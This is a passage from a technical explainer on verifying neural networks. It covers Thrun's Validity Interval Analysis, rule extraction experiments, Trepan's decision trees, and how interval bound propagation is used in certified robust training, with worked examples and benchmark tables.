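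On the slice where $x_2$ lies between 0 and 0.5, for example, the lower bounds on $h_1$ and $h_2$ start at 0.269 and 0.182. For the output's net input to be at most 0, $2h_3$ must be at least 0.269 + 0.182 + 0.2, so $h_3$ must be at least 0.326 and $x_1$ at least −0.73. The new bound on $x_1$ raises the lower bounds on $h_1$ and $h_2$, which raise the lower bound on $h_3$ again. The next three sweeps raise the lower bound on $x_1$ to −0.51, −0.31 and −0.14, and the tenth produces a contradiction. The slice from 0.5 to 1 takes nine sweeps. The two negative slices behave the same way because changing the sign of $x_2$ only swaps $h_1$ and $h_2$.

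Whether the proof succeeds depends on the direction of the cuts and on the backward phase. Four equal slices along $x_1$ are not enough, because VIA cannot complete the proof on the slice between 0 and 0.5. With forward intervals alone, even 64 equal squares are not enough, because the forward lower bound is still −0.007 on the square at the corner where both inputs reach 1.

Wang and colleagues use the same idea in ReluVal, a verifier that carries intervals forward and cuts the input box in half when the result is too loose. In the aircraft example, cutting the range of $y$ at 3 reduces the output interval from [0, 22] to [2, 20], which is just enough. They prove that, for a Lipschitz continuous network, repeated cutting brings the output interval as close as desired to the true range in a finite number of steps. A network is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than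 a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Sigmoid networks satisfy this condition, so the argument also applies to VIA.

Cutting a box into smaller pieces will therefore eventually prove every true rule about it, at least in exact arithmetic. If the rule is true, the lowest output activation in the box is above Θ, and once the pieces are small enough, the error in the bounds is smaller than the gap between that activation and Θ. A false rule is usually easy to disprove too. If the output activation is below Θ at some point, it is also below Θ at nearby points, so a program that tests the midpoint of each piece will eventually find one.

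In the remaining case, the output activation equals Θ at isolated points and never goes below it. The rule is then false, because class C requires an activation above Θ. However, the pieces that contain those points never produce a contradiction, and the midpoints may never land on them.

Computing time is a much more common obstacle. Cutting the range of one input into four parts gives only four boxes to check, but doing the same for each of ten inputs gives more than a million. De Weerdt, Chu and Mulder (2009), in *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis*, used intervals to find the best output of a fixed network over a given input space, and ran into the method's two major drawbacks, the dependency effect and heavy computation. ReluVal reduces the work by cutting the input that influences the output most, and it can check the boxes in parallel because they are independent.

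### Could any method settle every rule?

Complete methods exist for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their net input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. However, checking a rule on these networks is co-NP-complete, so it can take a very long time in the worst case. Nobody has shown that a complete method is possible for sigmoid networks. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) wrote in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that they knew of no algorithm guaranteed to finish with a correct answer on every such network.

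They also considered networks that may combine ReLUs, sigmoids and two other smooth functions. They proved that an algorithm for settling every verification question about these networks exists if and only if Alfred Tarski's exponential function problem has a positive answer. Such an algorithm is hard to find because it would solve Tarski's problem, which has been open since the 1950s. The problem asks whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function, which is part of the sigmoid's formula. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, still lists the problem as unsolved.

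A positive answer to Tarski's problem would follow from Schanuel's conjecture in number theory, which concerns the algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. *Verisig* (2018) uses this to argue that questions about which outputs a sigmoid network can reach are decidable if the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have proved a weak version of the conjecture, which *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (2026) traces to a theorem of James Ax, but that doesn't settle the problem.

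The difficulty disappears if the user accepts an answer that may be off by a small chosen tolerance. Isac and colleagues note that deciding whether an output can reach a threshold is then NP-complete. This fits what happens when the box is cut into pieces, since a tolerance removes the case in which the output activation touches Θ exactly. VIA's incompleteness is therefore mostly a practical matter. The three-unit rule has a comfortable margin, and VIA fails on it because of lost dependence, not because of Tarski's problem.

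### When is a rule "provably correct" on a real computer?

Rounding every bound outward, the usual remedy for rounding errors, does not make the rules in Thrun's 1993 report literally "provably correct" if the linear programming solver returns a wrong optimum.

Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues warn in *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima* that linear-program solvers sometimes fail or return a non-optimal answer without any sign of trouble. In VIA, a wrong optimum could lead to a false proof.

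The remedy they review comes from a 2004 paper by Neumaier and Shcherbina. A solver normally returns a set of multipliers, one for each constraint, along with its optimum. These multipliers give a bound that anyone can check without trusting the solver. Take the earlier constraint $2x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.847$, with both activations in [0, 1], and suppose VIA wants a lower bound on $x_1$. For any multiplier $\lambda$ that is not negative,

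$$x_1 = \lambda(2x_1 + x_2) + (1 - 2\lambda)x_1 - \lambda x_2$$

The best multiplier is 0.5. The first term is then at least 0.9235, the second is zero, and the third is at least −0.5, so $x_1$ is at least 0.4235. If the solver returns 0.49 by mistake, the same calculation gives 0.415, which is a slightly looser bound but still true. An error in the multiplier can loosen the bound but can't make it unsound, as long as the program rounds this short calculation in the safe direction.

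The method needs known bounds on every variable, which VIA's validity intervals always provide. A similar check works for contradictions. In the first worked example, adding the two conflicting inequalities gives $0 \le -0.144$, which proves the contradiction regardless of how the solver found it.

Even a method designed for rigour can contain errors. Guilbeau and colleagues found two in the 2004 formulas after their own optimisation software produced contradictory results. On a small investment problem with a true minimum of −18,000, the published formulas gave a supposedly safe lower bound of about −3,023. The corrected formulas gave −18,963. More than thirty other works had cited the 2004 paper, and none had reported the errors.

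Running the network also introduces rounding error, which *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) treats separately from rounding in the certifier's own calculations. Even with perfectly rigorous linear programs, VIA proves a rule about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. The program a user runs rounds at every unit, so its output activation can differ slightly from the exact one. The proof carries over to that program if the output activation stays above the threshold by more than this difference everywhere in the box. In the three-unit example, the smallest net input is 0.119, so ordinary rounding errors are far too small to matter.

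## Where did the candidate rules come from, and what did the experiments find?

VIA can only check rules it is given, so extracting rules from a network also requires a search for candidates. Thrun describes two search methods. One starts from a single input and enlarges a box around it for as long as VIA can prove the rule. The other starts from the whole input space and divides it until VIA can prove a rule for each piece.

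### Growing a box around one input

The growing search picks one input, the seed, and runs the network on it to find its class, say C. The seed is a box in which each lower bound equals its upper bound, so VIA can confirm its class by calculating the output. The search then moves a bound outward by a small amount and runs VIA on the larger box. If VIA proves the rule that every input in this box has class C, the search keeps the box and tries to enlarge it again.

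In Craven's example with three inputs, the seed has $x_1 = 0.5$, $x_2 = 0.2$ and $x_3 = 0.8$, and one possible enlargement lets $x_1$ take any value from 0.3 to 0.5 while the other two inputs stay fixed. A bound that reaches the end of the input's range no longer excludes anything, so it can be left out of the rule.

If VIA can't prove the rule for some box, it can't prove it for any box containing that one, because wider starting intervals never lead to tighter results. So once the search can't move a bound any further, it doesn't have to try that bound again.

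The final box depends on the order in which the search moves the bounds. Suppose two inputs lie in [0, 1] and the network outputs "yes" whenever $x_1 + x_2$ is below 1. Starting from the seed (0.2, 0.2), a search that widens $x_1$ first ends with a box of about 0.8 by 0.2 (area 0.16). A search that widens both inputs at the same rate ends with a box of about 0.5 by 0.5 (area 0.25). Neither box can grow further. Thrun's conference paper does not specify an order or a step size.

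### Splitting a general rule

The splitting search keeps a list of unproved rules, starting with the two most general, "every input is in C" and "no input is in C". When VIA proves a rule, the search removes it and its opposite from the list. When VIA fails to prove a rule, the search replaces it with more specific rules that together cover the same inputs, for example by cutting its box in two.

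Thrun writes that this continues until the list is empty and the rules describe the whole input space. That is realistic for discrete inputs, because repeated splitting eventually leaves single inputs, whose class VIA can always confirm. With real-valued inputs, some piece will always contain part of the boundary between the classes, unless the cuts fall exactly on it. Any rule that assigns such a piece a single class is false, so the user has to set a minimum piece size at which the search stops.

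For discrete inputs, the search tests general rules before specific ones. Craven points out that such a search can reach the same rule by several routes. For instance, "inputs 1 and 2 are true" is a special case of both "input 1 is true" and "input 2 is true". Adding conditions in a fixed order avoids testing the same rule twice. According to Craven, Thrun used this search for discrete inputs and the growing search for real-valued ones, but described no search for problems with both.

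Thrun also suggests taking candidate rules from a decision-tree learner, a program that builds a tree of yes-or-no questions from examples. The user would train it on the same data as the network and use VIA to check each rule in the tree. Thrun doesn't report trying this. Many of the rules would probably be false for the network near their edges, because they usually extend right up to the class boundary the tree learned from the data, and the network will put that boundary in a slightly different place.

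### The robot arm

Thrun's main experiment used the robot-arm network, which he trained on 8,192 examples. The arm, a Mitsubishi RV-M1, has five joints. A joint position counts as safe or unsafe depending on the height the network predicts for the arm's tip.

He used the growing search to extract rules for both classes. He drew joint positions at random and grew a new box from each one that no existing rule covered. The results below are averages. Coverage is the share of the input space's volume to which at least one rule applies.

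| Rules extracted | Average share of the space per rule | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

Some of the individual rules are impressively general. One seed had joint angles of 30°, 80°, 20°, 60° and −20°. A box in five dimensions has ten bounds, and the search removed eight of them, which left the rule

$$\text{if } \alpha_2 \le 90.5^\circ \text{ and } \alpha_3 \le 27.3^\circ, \text{ then safe}$$

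This rule covers 17.1% of all joint positions, and Thrun writes that he often found rules this general. The rule does not depend on $\alpha_1$, the angle of the base joint, which makes physical sense because turning the arm on its base does not change the height of the tip.

The set of rules as a whole is much less satisfactory. 10,000 rules are too many for a person to read, and they still give no answer for 15.6% of the joint positions. The boxes overlap heavily. Ten rules with an average share of 9.79% would cover almost the whole space if they did not overlap, but they cover less than a third of it. The volumes of all 10,000 boxes add up to 33.5 times the input space, so a covered joint position lies in about 40 boxes on average. The overlap arises because each new box starts from a seed outside the existing boxes but can grow over them. Thrun does not report any attempt to remove redundant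 rules.

Thrun writes that 11 rules are enough, on average, to cover more than half of the space, but the paper's table gives 30.2% for 10 rules and only 47.8% for 100. Both can't be right, because adding rules can't reduce coverage. The table is probably correct, since its last figure also appears in the text. If so, covering half of the space took more than 100 rules.

Thrun also says the network has four input units. This is almost certainly a slip, because the arm has five joints and the rule above starts from ten bounds. With five inputs, a full sweep of VIA would take 38 linear programs instead of 36.

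### Why coverage slows down near the boundary

Thrun found that seeds produced general rules near the middle of a class and specific rules near its boundary. He concluded that no finite number of rules will cover the space completely, because the boundary is highly non-linear.

Even a flat boundary causes this problem unless it is parallel to a side of the boxes. In the example where the network outputs "yes" when $x_1 + x_2$ is below 1, the "yes" region is a triangle, and one box can cover at most half of it. This leaves two smaller triangles of the same shape. Two more boxes can cover half of these, so three boxes cover 75% of the original triangle, seven cover 87.5%, and no finite number covers the whole triangle.

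The fit gets worse as the number of inputs grows. For $n$ inputs, the same kind of corner region contains all points whose coordinates are positive and add up to less than 1. Its volume is $1/n!$, and the largest box inside it has sides of length $1/n$, so the box covers a share of

$$\frac{n!}{n^n}$$

This is 50% for two inputs, 3.8% for five and 0.04% for ten. Approximating a preimage, the set of inputs that the network maps to a given set of outputs, has the same problem if the approximation is built from boxes.

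By a rough estimate, the number of rules must rise quickly as the boxes shrink. Boxes of width $w$ along a boundary leave an uncovered layer whose thickness is proportional to $w$. With $n$ inputs, the number of boxes needed to fill the space next to the boundary is proportional to $(1/w)^{n-1}$. Halving the thickness of the uncovered layer therefore takes twice as many boxes with two inputs and 16 times as many with five.

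Thrun's last result is somewhat better than this estimate. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 rules reduced the uncovered share from 38.4% to 15.6%, a factor of about 2.5, compared with the estimated 1.8 for five inputs. This is possibly because the height of the tip doesn't depend on all five joints, so the boundary is effectively simpler.

VIA's incompleteness makes the problem worse. Near the boundary, the output is close to its threshold, so even slightly loose bounds can prevent a proof. The search then stops enlarging a box before the box reaches the boundary.

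VIA can also test rules with linear conditions, and a single rule with the condition "$x_1 + x_2$ is below 1" could describe the whole triangle. But a curved boundary would still need many such rules, and someone would have to find the right constraints.

### The MONK's problems

Thrun also tested VIA on the MONK's problems, which came out of a comparison of learning algorithms at a 1991 summer school in Belgium. Thrun, Bala and colleagues (1991), in *The MONK's Problems*, describe imaginary robots with six attributes, such as head shape and jacket colour. There are 432 possible robots, and a learner sees some of them and has to work out which ones belong to a class:

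- In the first problem, a robot belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red.
- In the second, it belongs if exactly two of its six attributes have their first possible value.
- In the third, it belongs if its jacket is green and it holds a sword, or if its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal. About 5% of the training examples have the wrong label.

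In the conference paper, Thrun reports only that VIA "successfully extracted compact target concepts" from networks with the originally published weights. The paper contains no rules, rule counts or running times for these problems.

The claim is plausible for the first problem, because four simple rules describe the class: one for each of the three matching shapes and one for the red jacket. The second problem takes 15 simple rules, one for each pair of attributes that could have their first value. But if the network has an input for each attribute value, one linear condition is enough, which is that the six inputs for the first values add up to 2.

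The claim can't be literally true for the third problem if the rules cover every robot. Thrun and colleagues report that networks trained by backpropagation classified all 432 robots correctly in the first two problems. In the third, they classified only 93.1% correctly (about 30 errors), or 97.2% (about 12 errors) with weight decay, a training method that keeps weights small. A complete set of provably correct rules would reproduce those errors and so differ from the target concept.

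The MONK's problems are also an easy test of a proof method, because a computer can check any rule directly against all 432 possible robots.

### Later experiments and criticism

In *Knowledge Extraction from Radial Basis Function Networks and Multi-layer Perceptrons*, McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre independently tested VIA on two small problems, using code that Maire supplied. One was a noisy, real-valued version of exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. The other was classifying iris flowers by the size of their petals and sepals. For exclusive-or, they reduced a larger set of rules to the four most general. They warned that a network that has learned a complex function can produce a very large number of rules, and that the search is likely to miss some near the class boundaries.

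They compared these networks with radial basis function networks, in which each hidden unit responds to one region of the input space. Each hidden unit translates directly into one rule, so extraction needs no search. This method is simpler but works only for that kind of network.

Box-growing can work badly even when the target concept is simple. In *A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic*, Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez (2003) described a later method that also grew boxes from single points, but adjusted the bounds by gradient descent and calculated the output intervals by forward interval arithmetic. On the first MONK's problem, they extracted about 8,900 rules per network on average and covered 81.1% of the input space. Starting from a finer grid of points raised the average to about 47,200 rules, but coverage only to 81.3%.

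The number of rules also varied greatly between networks trained for the same task. On the second MONK's problem, the average was 7,288 rules, but 64 covered the whole space for one of the ten networks. These figures suggest that VIA's search would face similar difficulties, although they come from a different method with looser bounds. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues chose problems with at most six inputs because the computation needed to scan the space rises exponentially with the number of inputs.

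Other researchers commented mostly on VIA's rules and search, not its proofs. Duch, in *Understanding the data*, calls the rules "numerous" and "too specific", and wonders whether anyone has used the method much. Craven considers VIA perhaps the most general of the methods he reviews, but criticises it for lacking an efficient search and for often producing overly specific rules. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, object that Thrun had not developed a search that could find a concise set of rules.

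Thrun had anticipated much of this. He accepted that searching without knowledge of the problem could be very slow, but reported extracting rules from larger networks in reasonable time. The conference paper doesn't give the networks' sizes or the running times. He also pointed to a more efficient search that Craven and Shavlik had recently proposed, which could use VIA to check its rules.

The amount of computation is easy to underestimate. Suppose growing one box takes 50 attempts, five for each of its ten bounds, and each attempt takes one sweep of 38 linear programs. One rule then takes 1,900 linear programs, and 10,000 rules take 19 million. The programs are small, but the number of attempts per rule and the number of rules both grow with the number of inputs.

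On the number of rules, Thrun doubted that any technique would ever turn arbitrary networks into compact sets of accurate rules, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description". This is a reasonable defence of VIA as a proof method, but it is a large concession for a paper whose stated motive is to make networks comprehensible. He also argued that exact rules would matter more for deep networks, where the errors of approximate methods can accumulate from layer to layer, but his experiments did not test this.

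### Giving up proof for a readable tree

By contrast, Trepan, the black-box method that Craven developed with Shavlik, produces a small decision tree that gives an answer for every input, but without proof that the answer matches the network's.

Trepan first replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's own answers. It then grows the tree one question at a time. At each step, it expands the node $n$ where it could gain the most agreement with the network, which it measures by

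$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

Here $\text{reach}(n)$ is the estimated share of inputs that reach node $n$, and $\text{fidelity}(n)$ is the estimated share of those inputs on which the tree already agrees with the network.

An ordinary decision-tree learner has fewer and fewer examples as the tree gets deeper. Trepan avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the conditions leading to a node and using the network to classify them. In the published experiments, it considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each question. The questions can have the form "are at least $m$ of these $n$ conditions true?", which often replaces many simple rules.

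Trepan generates these inputs to resemble the training data rather than spreading them evenly over the input space. Craven argues that a concise tree may be unable to match the network everywhere, so the tree should match it best where real cases are likely to occur.

Trepan stops splitting a node when there is more than a 95% chance that at least 95% of the node's inputs belong to its most common class. A leaf can therefore contain inputs from other classes even when the statistical test is correct. Trepan also stops when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

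They tested it on four problems, using examples that they had kept out of training. Fidelity is the share of these examples on which the tree and the network agree:

| Problem | Input features | Network accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Fidelity | Average number of questions in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 57 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
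| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional voting | 15 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

The trees were also more accurate than those that C4.5, a standard decision-tree learner, built directly from the data. On the protein-coding problem, C4.5's tree used 155 questions and was 90.3% accurate. Trepan handled problems with many more inputs than the robot-arm problem and still produced trees a person could read.

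Trepan's fidelity figures are not directly comparable with VIA's coverage. After 10,000 rules, VIA covers 84.4% of the robot arm's input space, and every answer it gives there provably matches the network's. Trepan gives an answer for every case, but on the promoter problem about one answer in seven differs from the network's, and the tree doesn't show which ones. Coverage also weights all parts of the input space equally, whereas fidelity depends on which cases are in the test data.

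Trepan's tree is clearly more useful than thousands of boxes to someone who wants a general idea of what a network has learned. A few general rules with proofs may be better for the robot arm, even if the operator has to treat every uncovered position as unsafe, because a single position wrongly classified as safe could damage the machine.

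## How does it compare with interval bound propagation?

VIA's forward phase closely resembles interval bound propagation (IBP), a method used in current research. IBP starts from a box of inputs and calculates each layer's box from the previous layer's. Unlike VIA, it uses interval arithmetic instead of linear programs and has no backward phase. Researchers use it mainly to train image classifiers that provably keep their answer when the pixels change slightly.

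Later papers usually credit interval bound propagation to two works from 2018. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev trained networks on bounds from boxes and from more precise shapes in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues then showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that plain boxes, with a careful training schedule, beat the more precise methods on most of their tests.

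### The update in centre-and-radius form

IBP describes a box by its centre $\mu$ and its radius $r$, which is half its width in each direction. For a layer with weights $W$ and biases $\theta$, the box of net inputs has

$$\mu_{new} = W\mu + \theta, \qquad r_{new} = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix without its minus signs. The centre moves through the layer like any other point. Each incoming unit can shift a net input by at most its radius times the size of the weight, and in the worst case all the shifts go the same way. A rising transfer function then turns the two ends of each net-input interval, $\mu_{new} - r_{new}$ and $\mu_{new} + r_{new}$, into the ends of an activation interval.

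In the earlier aircraft example, $x$ lies in [4, 6] and $y$ in [1, 5], so the centre is (5, 3) and the radii are 1 and 2. The hidden unit $2x + 3y$ has centre 19 and radius 2 + 6 = 8, and the hidden unit $x + y$ has centre 8 and radius 3. Both are always positive, so a ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output is the first unit minus the second, so its centre is 19 − 8 = 11, but the radii still add, giving a radius of 8 + 3 = 11 and the interval [0, 22].

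### When VIA gives the same bounds

The linear programs in VIA's forward phase constrain both the earlier activations and the later net inputs. If the later intervals are all still [0, 1], the constraints on the net inputs have no effect.

What remains is a linear expression over a box. The activations can vary independently, so the maximum puts each $x_k$ at its upper bound if its weight is positive and at its lower bound if its weight is negative. With $\mu_k$ and $r_k$ as the centre and radius of the interval for $x_k$, this gives

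$$\max net_i = \sum_k w_{ik}\mu_k + \theta_i + \sum_k |w_{ik}|\,r_k$$

The minimum has a minus sign before the last sum. These are the IBP bounds, so finding them doesn't require a linear program. The same argument applies to the next layer, so VIA's first forward pass reproduces IBP exactly until it reaches a unit with a restricted interval.

Without an assumption about the output, VIA converges on IBP's bounds. Further sweeps change nothing, because the hidden intervals already follow from the earlier box. An assumption adds constraints, which can only shrink the set each linear program searches, so VIA's bounds are never looser than IBP's.

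It also follows that VIA can prove every rule that IBP can. If IBP's output interval lies entirely on the correct side of the threshold, assuming an output on the wrong side produces a contradiction in VIA's first forward pass. If the interval extends past the threshold, IBP can do nothing more, but VIA can propagate the assumption backward. VIA proved the rule about the network with two hidden units this way.

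Gowal and colleagues tighten the last step of IBP when checking whether one class beats another. Suppose the correct class has output $3h + 1$ and another class has output $2h$, where $h$ is a hidden activation in [0, 1]. If the outputs are bounded separately, the correct one is at least 1 and the other is at most 2, so the wrong class seems able to win. Subtracting the formulas first gives $2h - (3h + 1) = -h - 1$, which is at most −1, so the correct class always wins. Craven described the same linear condition for VIA with several output units.

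### The inverse step for a ReLU

Thrun's method needs the inverse of the transfer function to turn a bound on an activation into a bound on a net input. A ReLU has no ordinary inverse at 0, because every net input of 0 or less produces an activation of 0. The step still works if it returns all the net inputs that fit the interval:

| Activation interval | Net input | State of the unit |
|---|---|---|
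| $[a, b]$ with $a > 0$ | between $a$ and $b$ | on |
| $[0, b]$ with $b > 0$ | at most $b$, no lower bound | undecided |
| $[0, 0]$ | at most 0, no lower bound | off |

Thrun had already allowed infinite bounds for the sigmoid. The proof that VIA never removes an admissible activation still holds, because an activation lies in its interval exactly when its net input lies in the range given in the table.

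With ReLU activations, VIA must run its first forward pass before it uses the hidden intervals. An unknown ReLU activation starts at $[0, \infty)$, rather than the [0, 1] of a sigmoid, so without that pass some linear programs would have no finite optimum.

Both methods lose information at an undecided ReLU. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes how IBP keeps only the bounds on a unit's net input and activation and drops the relation between them. If the net input lies in [−1, 1], the activation lies in [0, 1], and the intervals allow an activation of 1 with a net input of −1. VIA also loses this relation, because the net input and the activation appear in separate linear programs. It can recover some of the lost information when an assumption about the output raises the activation's lower bound above 0, which raises the net input's lower bound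 as well.

A network from the lecture slides of Urban (2020), *Static Analysis of Neural Networks*, shows the ReLU version at work. Its inputs lie in [0, 1], and it computes

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2 + 4, \qquad h_2 = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 3$$

$$g_1 = 2h_1 + 3h_2, \qquad g_2 = h_1 - h_2$$

$$out = 0.5g_1 - 1.5g_2 - 8$$

The four hidden units are ReLUs, but their net inputs are always positive, so the output simplifies to $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ and lies in [−1, 1]. IBP gives the intervals [17, 24] for $g_1$, [0, 3] for $g_2$, and [−4, 4] for the output.

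Suppose the user wants to prove that the output stays below 2, which IBP can't do. VIA assumes the output is at least 2, which requires $g_1$ to be at least 20 and $g_2$ at most 1.33. This means $h_1$, one layer back, is at most 5.33 and $h_2$ is at least 3.47. These bounds restrict the input sum $x_1 + x_2$ to between 0.93 and 1.33, so $h_1$ is at least 4.93 and $h_2$ at most 3.67.

The first sweep also lowers the upper bound on $g_1$ to 22.67. In the second sweep, an output of 2 therefore requires $g_2$ to be at most 0.89. But $g_2$ is $h_1 - h_2$, which is now at least 1.27, so VIA reaches a contradiction and the property holds.

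### Putting the worst case into the loss

In certified training, the box contains every image that differs from a training image by at most $\varepsilon$ in each pixel. IBP calculates an interval for the output of each class. Gowal and colleagues then form a worst case from the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. If the correct class still has the largest value, the network classifies every image in the box correctly.

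The training loss combines the network's ordinary outputs $z$ with the worst-case outputs $\hat z$:

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z, y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct class, $\kappa$ sets the balance, and $\ell$ is cross-entropy, a standard measure of error that falls as the correct output rises above the others. Suppose the outputs for three classes are 2, −0.25 and 0.75, and the first class is correct. The ordinary loss is 0.33. If the intervals are [1, 3], [−1, 0.5] and [0, 1.5], the worst-case outputs are 1, 0.5 and 1.5, with a loss of 1.18. Training reduces the worst-case loss by changing the weights until the intervals no longer overlap.

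Every step of IBP is a multiplication, an addition or a simple transfer function, so backpropagation can calculate how each weight affects the worst-case loss. But training on this loss from the start is unstable. Gowal and colleagues begin with $\kappa = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, which is ordinary training, and then slowly lower $\kappa$ to about one half and raise $\varepsilon$ to its target. They found the gradual increase in $\varepsilon$ essential.

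### Cost and purpose

The two methods share a forward calculation but serve different ends:

| | IBP | VIA |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Forward | Forward and backward |
| Work for $n$ units feeding $m$ units | Two matrix products | $2(n + m)$ linear programs per visit |
| Result | Intervals for the outputs | A contradiction, or narrower intervals for any unit, including the inputs |
| Source of the input box | A small distance around a known example | The condition of a candidate rule |
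| Usual purpose | Training a network that is easy to verify | Proving rules about a network that already exists |

VIA requires far more computation than IBP. When 512 units feed another 512, IBP needs about 524,000 multiplications, which a graphics processor does almost instantly. VIA must solve 2,048 linear programs, each with 512 variables. The largest of the three networks in Gowal and colleagues' main comparison has about 230,000 hidden units. VIA would solve four linear programs per hidden unit in one sweep, or about 920,000 for a single image, and training repeats the calculation many times for every image.

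Bounds derived from a linear program are slower to compute than IBP's, even when the program isn't solved exactly. When Gowal and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each pass through the data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and 3.5 seconds with IBP. A method by Wong and colleagues, which derives its bounds from such an inexact solution, took two minutes.

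VIA would also make an awkward training signal. A run chains together the optima of many linear programs, although each optimum can usually be differentiated with respect to the weights. A successful run ends in a contradiction, which does not show by how much the rule holds, whereas IBP always returns a margin that training can increase.

### Why loose bounds work on networks trained with them

On a network that someone trained in the ordinary way, IBP is usually too loose to prove anything useful. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, explain the looseness with networks that have no transfer functions, where both the true range and the IBP range have simple formulas. With two weight layers, the output radii are

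$$r_{true} = |W_2 W_1|\,r, \qquad r_{IBP} = |W_2|\,|W_1|\,r$$

The true range is computed by adding contributions before taking the absolute value, so those with opposite signs can cancel. IBP takes absolute values first, which prevents this. In the aircraft example, $y$ reaches the output through one hidden unit with a total weight of 3 and through the other with −1. The true effect is 2, but IBP gives 4. Once $x$ is included in the same way, the true radius is 5 and the IBP radius is 11.

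Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the two radii the tightness, which is 5/11 or about 0.45 here and 0.25 in Urban's network. A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact. They proved that in networks with random initial weights, tightness falls polynomially with layer width and exponentially with the number of layers. This explains why a method that works on a small example fails on a deep network.

Training with IBP raises the tightness, because the loss penalises wide output intervals and training can narrow them by avoiding weights that cancel. Mao and colleagues found the same effect in ReLU networks, and found that training methods without IBP barely changed the tightness.

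This adaptation restricts the network's weights. IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. For networks with $d$ inputs, $d$ outputs and no zero weights, this leaves only $2d - 1$ of the $d^2$ signs in the combined weight matrix free. With ten inputs and ten outputs, 19 signs are free, and they determine the other 81. Such a network can represent far fewer functions, which is a plausible reason for its lower accuracy on unchanged images.

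Gowal and colleagues measured how much IBP still misses after such training by comparing it with an exact solver that had a time limit. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, IBP proved 31.6% of the test images robust at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and the solver proved 32.0%. At $\varepsilon = 2/255$, the figures were 44.1% and 50.0%. VIA's results must lie between IBP's and those of an ideal exact solver, so its backward phase could add very little on the first network and perhaps six percentage points on the second. It can add more on networks that were not trained for interval bounds.

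Training on tighter bounds does not produce better networks. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), the loosest bounds do best because they change relatively smoothly as the weights change. Tighter bounds describe the current network more accurately, but they give a loss that is harder to minimise.

### Certified training in 2026

The leading methods still use IBP, but most combine it with adversarial training, in which an attack searches the box for an image that the network misclassifies and the network learns from that image. The attack finds a loss that occurs somewhere in the box, so it underestimates the worst-case loss, while IBP overestimates it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses, and SABR applies IBP only to a smaller box around the image that the attack found.

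These mixed losses are no longer safe upper bounds. A separate verifier, slower and more precise than IBP, produces the proof after training. These methods therefore use IBP mainly to shape the network so that the later proof succeeds.

Researchers report two figures. Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves that no change of up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel alters the correct answer. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned several methods, including plain IBP. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, introduced AD-CERT, which combines IBP with lessons from a second network that has only had adversarial training. The table gives standard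 accuracy first and certified accuracy second, with the highest certified accuracy from either paper in the last column:

| Benchmark and $\varepsilon$ | Plain IBP, retuned | IBP with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.5% / 94.0% | 98.9% / 94.0% (AD-CERT) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 69.2% / 56.0% | 79.2% / 65.1% (AD-CERT) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.0% / 35.4% | 53.7% / 35.8% (AD-CERT) |
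| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 32.1% / 21.6% | 39.8% / 30.7% (MTL-IBP) |

The newer methods clearly help when the allowed change is small. For larger changes, Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress has stalled and that well-tuned older methods remain competitive. Gowal and colleagues had already reached 32.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in 2018, and eight years of work on ReLU networks have added less than four points. SortNet, a network design that limits how fast its outputs can change, reaches 40.4% on this test without ReLUs.

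Progress has been faster in relative terms on a harder problem, classifying ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Gowal and colleagues certified 6.1% of the images against perturbations of up to 1/255, and De Palma certifies 14.1%. Standard accuracy is still 28.6%.

Kaulen and colleagues also warn that these figures are too favourable, because researchers commonly choose training settings based on results on the test images. When the team used separate images instead, the results were almost always worse.

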